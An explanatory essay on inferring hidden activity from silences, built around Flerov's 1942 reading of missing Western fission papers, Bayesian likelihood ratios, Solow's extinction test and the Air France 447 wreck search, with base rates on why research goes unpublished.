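# Inferring hidden activity from absences and silences

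## What a silence can show and how to reason about it

An inference from silence uses the absence of expected output from a known source to draw a conclusion about what the source is hiding. Intelligence analysts draw such inferences about foreign governments, and outsiders draw them about laboratories and companies. In a well-known case from 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. He was right, but judging whether he had good grounds for his conclusion takes some history and a little probability theory.

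### Flerov and the missing papers

Flerov had worked in Leningrad under Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak were studying uranium with an ionisation chamber, an instrument that registers fissions. To their surprise, it kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Some uranium nuclei were splitting on their own, a process called spontaneous fission. After Germany invaded in June 1941, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, nuclear research stopped, and Flerov trained as an air force engineer.

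Late in 1941 Flerov got leave to travel to Kazan, where the evacuated institutes were working, and gave a seminar on the military use of nuclear energy. *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history drawn from the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes the reception as reserved, above all from Abram Ioffe, the head of the Leningrad institute. He also wrote to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov got no reply.

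A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books retells Flerov's story from *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway. Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and took this as a sign of a secret project, which made him more determined. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to ask for a meeting on nuclear research, warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work at home. He also wrote to Stalin's secretary and to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for bringing science into the war effort.

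According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, Flerov found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. A letter from the time describes a less complete gap. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether anyone could put nuclear energy to practical use, and Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's Uranium Commission, answered that Western publication on the subject had almost stopped over the past year. Like Flerov, he inferred that the work was continuing in secret, and he said the halt was his only reason for thinking so. Yet he also told the intelligence officers that a weapon was very unlikely during the war. The two men disagreed about the physics, and the missing papers could not settle that disagreement, because a government can classify work that leads nowhere.

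### The censorship behind the gap

The papers had stopped because American physicists had agreed among themselves to stop publishing them. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the main instigator was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been urging secrecy about chain reactions since 1935. Szilard's alarm in 1939 came partly from an inference like Flerov's. As he remembered it, a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris with the words "Joliot's experiments secret", and he concluded that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot was looking for the neutrons that might sustain a chain reaction. Joliot had not begun fission experiments when the telegram's recipient last visited him, and Weart could not establish what the message was about, but Szilard turned out to be right about Joliot.

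Leo Szilard wrote to Joliot in February 1939, suggesting that they might have to keep results on neutrons from fission out of print. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia, had first answered the idea with "Nuts!" but agreed in March to delay the group's papers. The plan failed because the French had already published that fission releases neutrons, and they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. That note persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and it set off official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

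After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld fission work. Americans went on publishing, with a few exceptions that Szilard arranged one at a time. He held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He also wanted Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and the measurement stayed secret. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

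The American government had a uranium committee by then, but it did almost nothing. At its meeting of 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves. They did so that June, after two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward plutonium in the *Physical Review* and drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Research Council committee to propose a voluntary plan to journal editors. Authors would submit fission papers to his group, which would approve the harmless ones, circulate the sensitive ones to a few people, and publish those later with their original dates. Within weeks the plan covered all American fission research, and Weart stresses that no government helped run it.

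The American papers stopped appearing in the summer of 1940. President Roosevelt gave the order to explore a bomb in October 1941, according to Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). For more than a year, then, a circle of worried physicists and a nearly idle committee were behind the American silence. Someone reasoning as Flerov did in the autumn of 1940 would have been right that Americans were hiding results but wrong that they were building a bomb. By 1942 that conclusion had become true, although the journals looked much the same.

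A second silence concerned Flerov's own work. He and Petrzhak reported spontaneous fission in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and no American responded. The bookseller and blogger Ptak, citing a book by the physicist Herbert York, quotes Igor Golovin, an associate of Kurchatov's, as saying that "the complete lack of any American response" was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that a bomb was under way. Ptak thinks nobody responded because the authorities were protecting the bomb project. Weart's chronology suggests that Breit's committee was responsible instead, since the report appeared in the volume after the one with the Berkeley letter, just as the voluntary plan was taking hold. This silence is weaker evidence than the halt in publication, because good papers are often ignored. Ptak's post opens with several examples, including Gregor Mendel's paper on heredity. Golovin was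 also speaking years later, when the outcome was well known.

### What Moscow already knew

By the time Flerov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence already had far better evidence in its files. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists advising the British government, reported that about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take about two or three years. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, found the Cambridge agents' material suspiciously good and feared a trap.

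Missing papers could in principle have helped with that doubt, because a British agent who might have passed on a forgery could not have kept papers out of the *Physical Review*.

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order, drafted by Ioffe, for the Academy to resume work on uranium and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb or a nuclear fuel was feasible. Historians give Flerov's letter a modest share of the credit. The museum's profile of Flerov leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. Kaftanov later recalled that Flerov's letter to him, along with material from military intelligence, moved him to approach Ioffe, and that the two of them then signed the short note on which the order was based. *Атомная эра* follows this account. According to a note from the Wilson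 Center, a research institute in Washington, both scientists and spies prodded Stalin. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), described a bitter dispute among Russians, with national pride at stake, about whether scientists or the intelligence services deserved more credit for the Soviet bomb. The letter most likely mattered through its influence on Kaftanov, and it mattered because he was also receiving stolen documents.

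### Two inferences that run in opposite directions

Flerov treated an absence as a sign that something was there, but people more often reason the other way. If no bear tracks cross the snow around a cabin, probably no bear has come by. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers that no stranger came because the watchdog did not bark. The tracks and the barking are both missing traces. A missing trace is a sign that we would expect a hidden activity to leave but that nobody has found, and it counts as evidence against the activity.

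A silence can be evidence for or against hidden activity, depending on whether the activity would make the silence more or less likely. Bears leave tracks in snow, so clean snow is evidence against a bear. Secret weapons work keeps papers out of journals, so when physicists who have been publishing on fission stop, they may have started work that they want to conceal.

A bomb project removes papers from the journals, but it also needs ore, buildings and a great deal of electricity. Suppose an observer in 1942 had found the journals empty of relevant papers, and had also searched competently for new plants and found none. The missing papers would have been evidence for a project, and the absence of new plants would have been evidence against one. Adding them together as two suspicious gaps would have been a mistake. To combine them, the observer would have needed some measure of how strong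 each piece of evidence was.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Probability theory supplies that measure. Let H be the hypothesis that a source is running a hidden programme, and let S be the observation that the source has gone silent. P(H | S) means the probability of H given S. Bayes' theorem relates it to quantities that an analyst can try to estimate:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

Write the same equation for the hypothesis that there is no programme, divide the first by the second, and P(S) drops out. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

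P(H | S) / P(not-H | S) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | not-H)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after the observation. The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before it. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation raises the odds if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. Clean snow has a ratio below 1 for the hypothesis of a bear. If Flerov was right, empty journals had a ratio above 1 for the hypothesis of a bomb project.

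Suppose an analyst gives a laboratory a 10% chance of running a secret programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a laboratory with such a programme would fall silent with probability 0.8, and one without it with probability 0.2, because people also stop publishing for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the laboratory falls silent, she multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. This is about three times her initial estimate, but the laboratory still probably has no secret programme.

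If the laboratory keeps publishing, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. The odds fall to 1 to 36 and the probability to 1/37, about 2.7%. Counting cases makes the arithmetic easier to see. Among 1,000 laboratories that fit her estimates:

| | Falls silent | Keeps publishing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No programme | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
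| Share with a programme | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |

The bottom row contains a constraint that is easy to miss. Before she looks, the analyst expects silence with probability 0.26 and continued output with probability 0.74. Weight the two possible results by those chances and they average back to where she began: 0.26 × 30.8% is 8%, 0.74 × 2.7% is 2%, and the sum is 10%. This holds for any numbers, because every laboratory with a programme has to fall into one column or the other:

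P(S) × P(H | S) + P(not-S) × P(H | not-S) = P(H)

An average cannot lie below both of the figures that go into it, so if silence would raise the analyst's suspicion, continued output has to lower it. An analyst who takes a halt in publication as proof of a secret, but would also have taken a steady flow of papers as a cover for one, has made an arithmetical error. Covers do exist, but an analyst who believes that this laboratory would keep publishing to hide a secret has to account for that beforehand, by reducing the 0.8 probability that a laboratory with a secret would fall silent. If that probability were only 0.2, the same as for an innocent laboratory, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and silence would not be evidence either way.

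The constraint also fixes the relative size of the two shifts. She expected silence less than continued output, so silence shifts her estimate more, by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 7 in the opposite direction for continued output. The two shifts cancel when each is multiplied by its probability.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. A silence with a ratio of 4 raises a prior of 1% to about 4%, and a prior of 50% to 80%. Flerov's prior must have been high. He had made one of the main discoveries in the field, he believed a bomb was possible, and he knew that physicists in several countries had been seeking the same results until the war.

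His likelihood ratio is harder to defend. The numerator, the probability of silence if there was a bomb project, was surely high, since a country building an atomic bomb would hardly let its physicists write about it. The denominator, the probability of silence if there was no project, was higher than he seems to have allowed, as he could have seen in his own country. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because the physicists were busy with other war work and the main cyclotron was stuck in Leningrad. A paper by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton that put the critical mass of a bomb at ten kilograms went unpublished when Germany invaded. An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet journals early in 1942 would have inferred a Soviet bomb project several months before there was one. The missing papers were strong evidence that Western physicists had turned away from open work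 on fission, fairly strong evidence that they were withholding results on purpose, and weaker evidence of a bomb.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" appears to rule out half of this reasoning, because taken literally it means that a missing trace never counts against anything. It is popular with statisticians, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

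The philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2009 that this cannot be right. His argument rests on the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, to a degree that the ratio of the two probabilities measures. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober's paper, sets the argument out with a fossil hunt. An expedition goes looking for a form intermediate between two living species, and a find would support the view that the species share an ancestor. Let e be the find and h the hypothesis. Then as a matter of plain arithmetic:

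P(e | h) > P(e | not-h) if and only if P(not-e | h) < P(not-e | not-h)

If finding the fossil would count for common ancestry, failing to find it must count against it. Strevens calls this the risk principle. A test can support a hypothesis only if it could also have counted against it. This is also why the analyst could not treat everything the laboratory might do as grounds for more suspicion. Sober therefore suggested reading the slogan charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is, in many interesting cases, only very weak evidence of absence.

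Strevens found that reading too charitable, since it has the wearers of the T-shirt meaning the opposite of what they say. He suggested that they are talking about objective evidence, whose strength everyone can agree on. The simpler hypothesis that the intermediate form once existed illustrates the problem. If the form never existed, everyone agrees that the expedition is certain to find no fossil of it. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how often their bones fossilized and whether anyone dug in the right place, and experts will differ on every item. They will agree that the failure counts against the form's existence but disagree about how much. Strevens argues that without knowing how much, they cannot decide whether the form never existed or nobody has looked hard enough.

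A successful find does not have this problem. If the form never existed, the chance of finding its fossil is zero, so a single fossil shows that it did, whatever we assume about the odds of fossilisation. When a find is used to test common ancestry, the unknown chances of a fossil forming and being found appear in both the top and the bottom of the likelihood ratio. They cancel, leaving only the chance that the form existed under each hypothesis. They do not cancel for a failed search. Strevens admits that, on this reasoning, no amount of fruitless digging short of searching everywhere would count as scientific evidence that something is not there. He calls that a rather extreme doctrine, and says he is interpreting the slogan rather than defending it.

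Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions under which the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. The observer must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the observer must take into account everything else they know. When all three hold, looking for the evidence and not finding it lowers the probability of the hypothesis.

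The third condition rules out cases in which a missing trace shows nothing. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally probable with or without a bear, so it is no longer evidence either way. Someone who stayed indoors also learns nothing from seeing no tracks, since they would see none even if a bear had come by. Stephens notes that his argument gives the direction in which belief should move but not how far, and that other evidence may outweigh the missing trace. He also allows that Rumsfeld may have meant only that a failed search does not logically prove absence, which is true.

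The same conditions apply to a silence, but with the inequality reversed. Silence must be more probable with a hidden programme than without one, and the observer must have followed the source closely enough to know its usual output and must take into account other facts that would explain the gap. Flerov met the second condition because he knew the literature well. He was weaker on the third, for the reason that Soviet journals illustrate.

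Strevens's worry about magnitude is, if anything, more serious for silences than for fossils. With a missing trace, one of the two probabilities is usually close to 1 and undisputed, so people argue only about the chance that a search would have missed the thing had it been there. With a silence, they can dispute both how likely a source with something to hide is to stay quiet and how likely an innocent one is. In the laboratory example, with a prior of 10%, one analyst puts the chance of silence at 0.9 if the laboratory has something to hide and 0.1 if it doesn't, which gives a posterior of 50%. Her colleague's estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 give 14%. They agree that the silence is suspicious, but they can't determine from the silence alone whose estimates are more accurate.

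That would be a poor basis for a scientific paper, but it can be enough for a decision, depending on the resources the decision requires. In September 1942, Stalin ordered a special laboratory and a report on whether a bomb was possible, a response that suits a probability of 14% nearly as well as one of 50%.

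## Establishing that something is missing

In the laboratory examples, the silence was a given. In practice an analyst has to establish it, and she starts by writing down what output she expected, from whom, where and by what date. Flerov hardly needed to do this, because a whole field does not stop publishing by chance. A single group is harder to judge, because small groups publish little in some years anyway.

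### How surprising is an empty year?

Suppose a group has averaged four papers a year and then publishes none for a year. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If λ is the expected number of papers, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Under a Poisson model, the chance of seeing no papers when λ are expected is e^(−λ). A group that averages four papers a year therefore has a 1.8% chance of an empty year if nothing about it has changed. Six months without a paper is much weaker evidence of a change, because only two papers are expected in that time and the chance of seeing none is 13.5%. The chance falls to 5% when three papers are expected. That takes nine months for this group and three years for one that averages a single paper a year.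 An analyst who watches fifty groups like the first should expect about one of them to have an empty year by chance.

Papers do not really arrive independently, though. One project may produce three of them, or several authors may aim at the same conference deadline and then spend a year building the next experiment. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the underlying rate vary from year to year. It has a second parameter, the dispersion r, and smaller values of r mean stronger clustering. The chance of an empty year becomes

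P(0) = (r / (r + λ))^r

With r = 1 and λ = 4 this is 1/5, or 20%. The group still averages four papers a year, but an empty year is now eleven times as likely.

| Dispersion r | Variance of the yearly count | Chance of an empty year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 12 | 11% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.5% |
| No clustering (Poisson) | 4 | 1.8% |

Past counts can be used to estimate r roughly. In the Poisson model the variance equals the mean, and in the negative binomial it is λ + λ²/r. A record of 2, 6, 4, 2 and 6 papers has a mean of 4 and a sample variance of 4, which fits the Poisson model. A record of 0, 11, 2, 1 and 6 has the same mean but a variance of 20.5, which suggests an r of about 1. That group has also already had one empty year. Five years of counts are too few to estimate r precisely, so a range is better than a single figure of 1.8%.

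The choice of model affects the final estimate considerably. Even if a secret programme were certain to silence the group, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.018, or about 55, in the Poisson case and 1/0.2, or 5, in the clustered case. From a prior of 10%, the first ratio would raise her estimate to 86% and the second to only 36%. Both estimates are upper limits, because every ordinary reason for not publishing increases the ratio's denominator.

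### Solow's test for extinction

Conservation biologists have a similar problem with species that nobody has seen for a while. They used to rely on rules of thumb, such as declaring a species extinct after fifty years without a sighting. Smith and Solow's *Missing and presumed lost* mentions the coelacanth as a warning, because nobody had recorded this fish until a living one turned up in 1938. In 1993 Andrew Solow, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, proposed a test that accounts for how often people used to see the species.

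Let T be the length of the observation period, n the number of sightings and t the time of the last one. Assume that the species is still there and that people see it at a constant rate. Then each sighting is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, and has a chance of t/T of falling before time t. The chance that all n of them do so is

p = (t/T)^n

This is a p-value, the probability of a final gap at least this long if nothing has changed. It works just as well for papers. If a group published ten papers in five years, the last at the end of year four, the p-value is (4/5)^10, or about 0.11, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. It would fall below 0.05 if the group published nothing for about five more months.

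Unlike the Poisson calculation, Solow's test does not require the analyst to know the true rate. For a group that published twenty papers in five years and none in the sixth, the test gives a probability of (5/6)^20, or 2.6%. The Poisson figure is slightly lower, at 1.8%, because it treats the estimated average of four papers a year as the true rate.

The test makes other assumptions, which *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) sets out. If the analyst measures time from the first paper, she must leave that paper out of n, and the ten-paper record then gives 0.13. Sightings must also be independent, so several from the same place on the same day may count as one. If the ten papers came from only five projects, an analyst who counted projects would get (4/5)^5, or 0.33, and the silence would look unremarkable.

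The assumption of a constant rate fails most often. Smith and Solow applied three versions of the test to the Caribbean monk seal, which was sighted in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952 but not in the next 59 years. A constant rate gave a p-value of 0.022. Letting the rate decline before extinction, as it would for a dwindling population, gave 0.17. A third version, which uses only the most recent sightings and needs no model of the rate, gave 0.072. Smith and Solow saw no sign of a decline before 1952, and the third version needs a much longer record than this one, so 0.022 is probably the best figure for the seal. The declining-rate version would be the natural choice for a research group that was already losing people or money.

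People also misread what the p-value measures. *Circumstantial evidence for the presence of monk seals in the West Indies* (Boyd and Stanfield, 1998) reported that Solow had put the probability of the seal's survival at 0.053. That number is (37/77)^4, the p-value for a record ending in 1992. It is the probability of such a gap if the seal had survived. Working out how likely the seal is to have survived also requires the prior probability of survival and a measure of how well extinction explains the record.

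Solow's 1993 paper included a Bayesian version that takes both into account. It is a likelihood ratio that compares survival with extinction at some unknown moment in the period, with every moment equally likely. As McCrea and colleagues give it, the ratio is

(n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

For the seal in 1992 this ratio is 0.37. Someone who began with even odds would then have given the seal a 27% chance of survival, five times the figure that Boyd and Stanfield reported. For the ten-paper record the ratio is 1.4, so the silent fifth year slightly favours the view that the group is still active. This is because the rival hypothesis is vague about when the group stopped. A group that stopped at a random moment in the five years would probably have stopped during the first four, and the record rules that out. If the analyst had a reason independent of the gap itself to expect a halt in year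 five, such as the outbreak of a war, the ratio would swing to about 3.6 to 1 in favour of a halt.

### Gaps in the observer's view

All these calculations treat an item that nobody saw as one that did not exist. But the number of sightings depends on how hard people look as well as on how many animals there are. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody found between 1997 and 2014, even in exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006.

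Boyd and Stanfield made a similar complaint about the monk seal, which several expeditions had looked for without finding. In 1997 they showed pictures of nine animals to 93 people in Haiti and Jamaica, nearly all of them fishermen, and asked which ones they had seen. Twenty-one people picked the monk seal. Far fewer picked the animals that Boyd and Stanfield did not expect fishermen there to meet: two picked the walrus, four the harbour seal and four the sea-lion. From the answers they estimated that a fisherman in the area saw about 0.19 monk seals a year. On the Poisson model, a full year of fishing there would pass without a sighting 83% of the time, and a visiting expedition had almost no chance of one. The interviews did not establish that the seal survives, and Smith and Solow still gave 1952 as its last sighting more than a decade later. But Boyd and Stanfield were right that brief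 surveys prove little about such a rare animal.

The detection probability is the chance that an observer would have seen something had it been there. If λ papers are expected and an analyst would find each with probability d, she should expect to see λ × d papers, and her chance of seeing none rises from e^(−λ) to e^(−λd). With publications, d can fall for several mundane reasons.

Publication delay is the most common reason papers seem to be missing. Papers take months to get from submission to print and longer to reach a database, so the latest year in any index looks thin. If the index holds only 60% of last year's papers when the analyst searches it, the chance of finding none from a group that normally publishes four a year is e^(−2.4), or 9%. Delay can also hide the start of a real silence, because papers already submitted keep coming out after a group has stopped submitting. Sorting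 papers by submission date helps to place that start, but the most recent submissions will still be missing.

An index can also stop covering a journal, or load a conference's proceedings a year late. Every group that publishes there then appears to go quiet at once, which is easy to notice by checking a few unrelated groups. Changes in affiliation are harder to spot. Authors move and institutions merge, and a search for "Google Brain" shows a steep decline after 2023 because Google combined that team with DeepMind. Following the people by name is safer. The group may also have switched from journal articles to preprints, patents, technical reports or, as AI companies have done, blog posts. A count of journal articles would show any of these changes as silence. Defining the expected output as results, wherever they appear, fixes this, although a blog post may contain much less than the paper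 it replaced, and that loss is worth measuring separately.

### The search for Air France 447

Detection probability decided the course of the search for Air France flight 447, one of the most expensive ever made at sea. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, in an area without radar coverage. French air accident investigators concluded from its automatic messages that it had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position, a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres. Ships found the first floating debris five days after the disappearance.

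Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that sends out sound pulses under water for at least 30 days. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the investigators' account, puts the beacons' range at two to three kilometres at most. The seabed was about that deep or deeper, so two tugs towed US Navy hydrophones far below the surface while a French nuclear submarine listened elsewhere. In 31 days they covered about 22,000 square kilometres and heard no beacon. On 22 and 23 June, one of the tugs twice towed its hydrophone to within about 2,400 metres of a beacon, and each time an operator had half an hour to hear it.

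The searchers took the silence to mean that the wreck was somewhere else. When the BEA graded each square by how reliably the ships had searched it, it assumed that the beacons were working. In August 2009 a ship scanned an unsearched strip of seabed with sonar and found nothing. In the spring of 2010 two ships scanned another 6,300 square kilometres. Drift calculations also led the searchers to the wrong place that year. A group of oceanographers had calculated how bodies and debris must have drifted, and had drawn a rectangle that they thought had a 95% chance of containing the wreck, but the wreck was outside it. That May the French Navy reported beacon-like signals in the submarine's recordings, and the BEA diverted its remaining ship for several days to a spot that turned out to be 40 nautical miles from the wreck.

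In July 2010 the BEA asked Metron, an American consulting firm, to review everything and map where the wreck might be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Metron's prior combined three distributions, the first of which was spread evenly over the whole circle and weighted 35%. The second, also weighted 35%, was concentrated around the last known position, because in nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising height, every aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles. The third came from the drift calculations and was weighted 30% because the currents were so uncertain. Metron represented the result as 75,000 equally probable points.

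Then they went through the failed searches in order. For each search, they estimated p_d at every point, the probability that the search would have found the wreck if it was there. They multiplied the point's weight by 1 − p_d and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. For the sonar searches, they set p_d at 0.9 inside the scanned areas. They found it hard to explain why aircraft and ships had seen no debris for almost six days, so they assigned a 70% probability that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

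The beacons required the most judgement. INFORMS's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), which Stone wrote soon after the discovery, notes that data from past crashes showed the beacons to be highly reliable and made a double failure look very unlikely. The team still allowed for one. It assumed that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and that the hydrophones had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon if they passed within 1,730 metres to the side. If the two beacons survive or fail together, the detection probability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If they fail independently, there are two chances of detection and the probability rises to 0.92. The team gave the first case three-quarters of the weight and arrived at 0.77. A silent pass therefore multiplied the weight of a point by 0.23, rather than by zero as it would have if the team had trusted the beacons and hydrophones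 completely.

Stone and colleagues remained uneasy and drew a second map that assumed both beacons had failed. The BEA published the study in January 2011 and began a new search near the centre of the circle in late March. After about a week, sonar images showed a debris field 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. It lay in water that the hydrophones had covered and in a high-probability area of the second map. The three failed undersea searches had cost about €21 million, and the successful one cost about €4 million.

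With hindsight, the team thought it should have calculated the wreck's location and the beacons' state together. A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 possible crashes, half of them in the area the hydrophones swept, and both beacons fail in 20% of crashes. The hydrophones miss a working beacon 10% of the time. Sonar later scans everywhere else and misses a wreck there 10% of the time.

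| | Before any search | Still possible after the hydrophones hear nothing | Still possible after sonar fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swept area, beacons working | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Swept area, beacons dead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elsewhere, beacons working | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| Elsewhere, beacons dead | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 190 |
| Share in the swept area | 50% | 22% | 74% |
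| Share with dead beacons | 20% | 31% | 58% |

The silence was evidence that the wreck was not in the swept area, so it was reasonable to look elsewhere first. But each failed search elsewhere made it more likely that the beacons were dead, which weakened the evidence against the swept area. A searcher who had set that area's probability to zero could never have come back to it, because a probability of zero stays zero however many other searches fail. Welsh (2014) likewise points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the new search would have missed the wreck if the team had ruled out the area as already searched.

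Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to use Bayesian methods to plan the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh was less sure that the method made the difference, since a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties someone decides to include. His doubt seems fair, because the oceanographers reviewed their own failure to locate the wreckage and, according to their presentation *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, were proposing a circle of 20 nautical miles around the last known position by the autumn of 2010.

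Nobody knows for certain why the hydrophones detected nothing. A remotely operated vehicle recovered one beacon, still attached to the voice recorder, and it did not work properly even with a fresh battery. Stone and colleagues inferred from this that the crash had disabled both beacons. The BEA called the test inconclusive because, more than two years after the accident, nobody could tell how badly the beacons had been damaged or whether they could have sent a normal signal just after the crash. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, argued that the hydrophones would very probably have detected a working beacon. The crews had not recorded the raw sound, so nobody could check it later for a faint signal.

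The sonar crews had a better check on their equipment. They kept detecting objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so they knew the sonar was working and had good reason to trust it when it showed no wreck. An analyst can test a publication index similarly, by searching it for recent papers she already knows about from comparable groups. If it returns eight out of ten, her detection probability is about 0.8, and the chance of finding nothing from the four-a-year group is e^(−3.2), about 4%, before any allowance for clustering.

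## Innocent explanations and how common they are

Once an analyst has ruled out chance and gaps in her own coverage, she should list the innocent explanations for a silence, meaning any causes other than the hidden activity she suspects. These include a company guarding a profitable method and a scientist taking parental leave. She should also estimate how often each cause occurs, because together these estimates determine the probability of silence without a hidden programme, which is the denominator of her likelihood ratio.

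### Why research goes unpublished

The best counts of innocent reasons for silence come from medicine, where about half of all studies are never published. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, collected 54 surveys of investigators about why their studies went unpublished. In the median survey, 85% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority, with a median of 33% and a range of 11% to 60% across surveys. Journal rejection accounted for only 6%.

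A group whose main line of work fails may have nothing to report for a year or two while it starts another. Investigators blamed a negative or unimportant result for 12% of unpublished studies, and another 15% were incomplete or still running. Problems with authors, such as job changes and quarrels between colleagues, accounted for 10%, and trouble with a sponsor or funder for 9%. The 9% figure comes from only four surveys and may be too low, because an investigator whose sponsor had forbidden publication might well blame lack of time instead.

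A reorganisation can make a laboratory publish less even if nobody leaves. In 1989 IBM began to require its scientists to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance points through patents, and its technical disclosures fell markedly. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, a 2018 study of American companies by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, reports this example and a similar effect from takeovers. Scientists at companies acquired between 1997 and 2004 published less after the acquisition than in the three years before it, by about a third of the sample average. Earlier acquisitions had no such effect.

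Budget cuts tend to affect many groups at once. Brookings' *Attacks on research and development could hamper technological innovation* (2025) describes how the Trump administration cancelled grants for various research projects in 2025. If one group goes quiet, an analyst can check whether others with the same funder did too.

Legal concerns also delay or prevent publication. *Publication and related biases in health services research*, a review, cites a survey of academics who evaluate health information systems, some of whom gave "political or legal reasons" for not publishing. In companies the usual worry is patents, since a company that publishes early can lose its claim. Some delays are embargoes with a set end date. Patent offices generally publish applications eighteen months after filing, and security researchers commonly give a software maker ninety days to fix a flaw before they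 describe it publicly. If the silence continues past that date, the embargo no longer explains it.

Commercial secrecy, or withholding results to keep an advantage over competitors, can last indefinitely. It is deliberate and can silence a whole laboratory at once, so it is the innocent explanation most easily mistaken for a state programme.

### How often scientists miss a year

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, searched Scopus, a large index of scientific literature, for everyone who published anything between 1996 and 2011. Of 15,153,100 author records, 150,608 (just under 1%) had at least one item in each of the sixteen years.

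About 58% of the records had items in only one year, and many of those authors were probably trainees or support staff. Nobody expected more papers from them, so their absence does not count as a silence, and it would be wrong to conclude that 99% of scientists fall silent.

People with long records give a more useful base rate. About 88% of scientists who had published nine years running also published in the tenth, and after thirteen years the figure was about 92%. As a check, Ioannidis and his co-authors picked twenty scientists at random from the 18,346 who had published every year from 1997 to 2011, and eighteen of them published again in 2012. Even a scientist who has not missed a year in a decade therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of missing the next. Many such gaps are temporary. Another 73,145 authors, about a third of the steadiest in the index, missed exactly one year between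 1997 and 2010 and published in all the others. Three times as many authors had an unbroken record when it was measured in two-year periods instead of single years, so an analyst who waits for a second blank year will raise far fewer false alarms.

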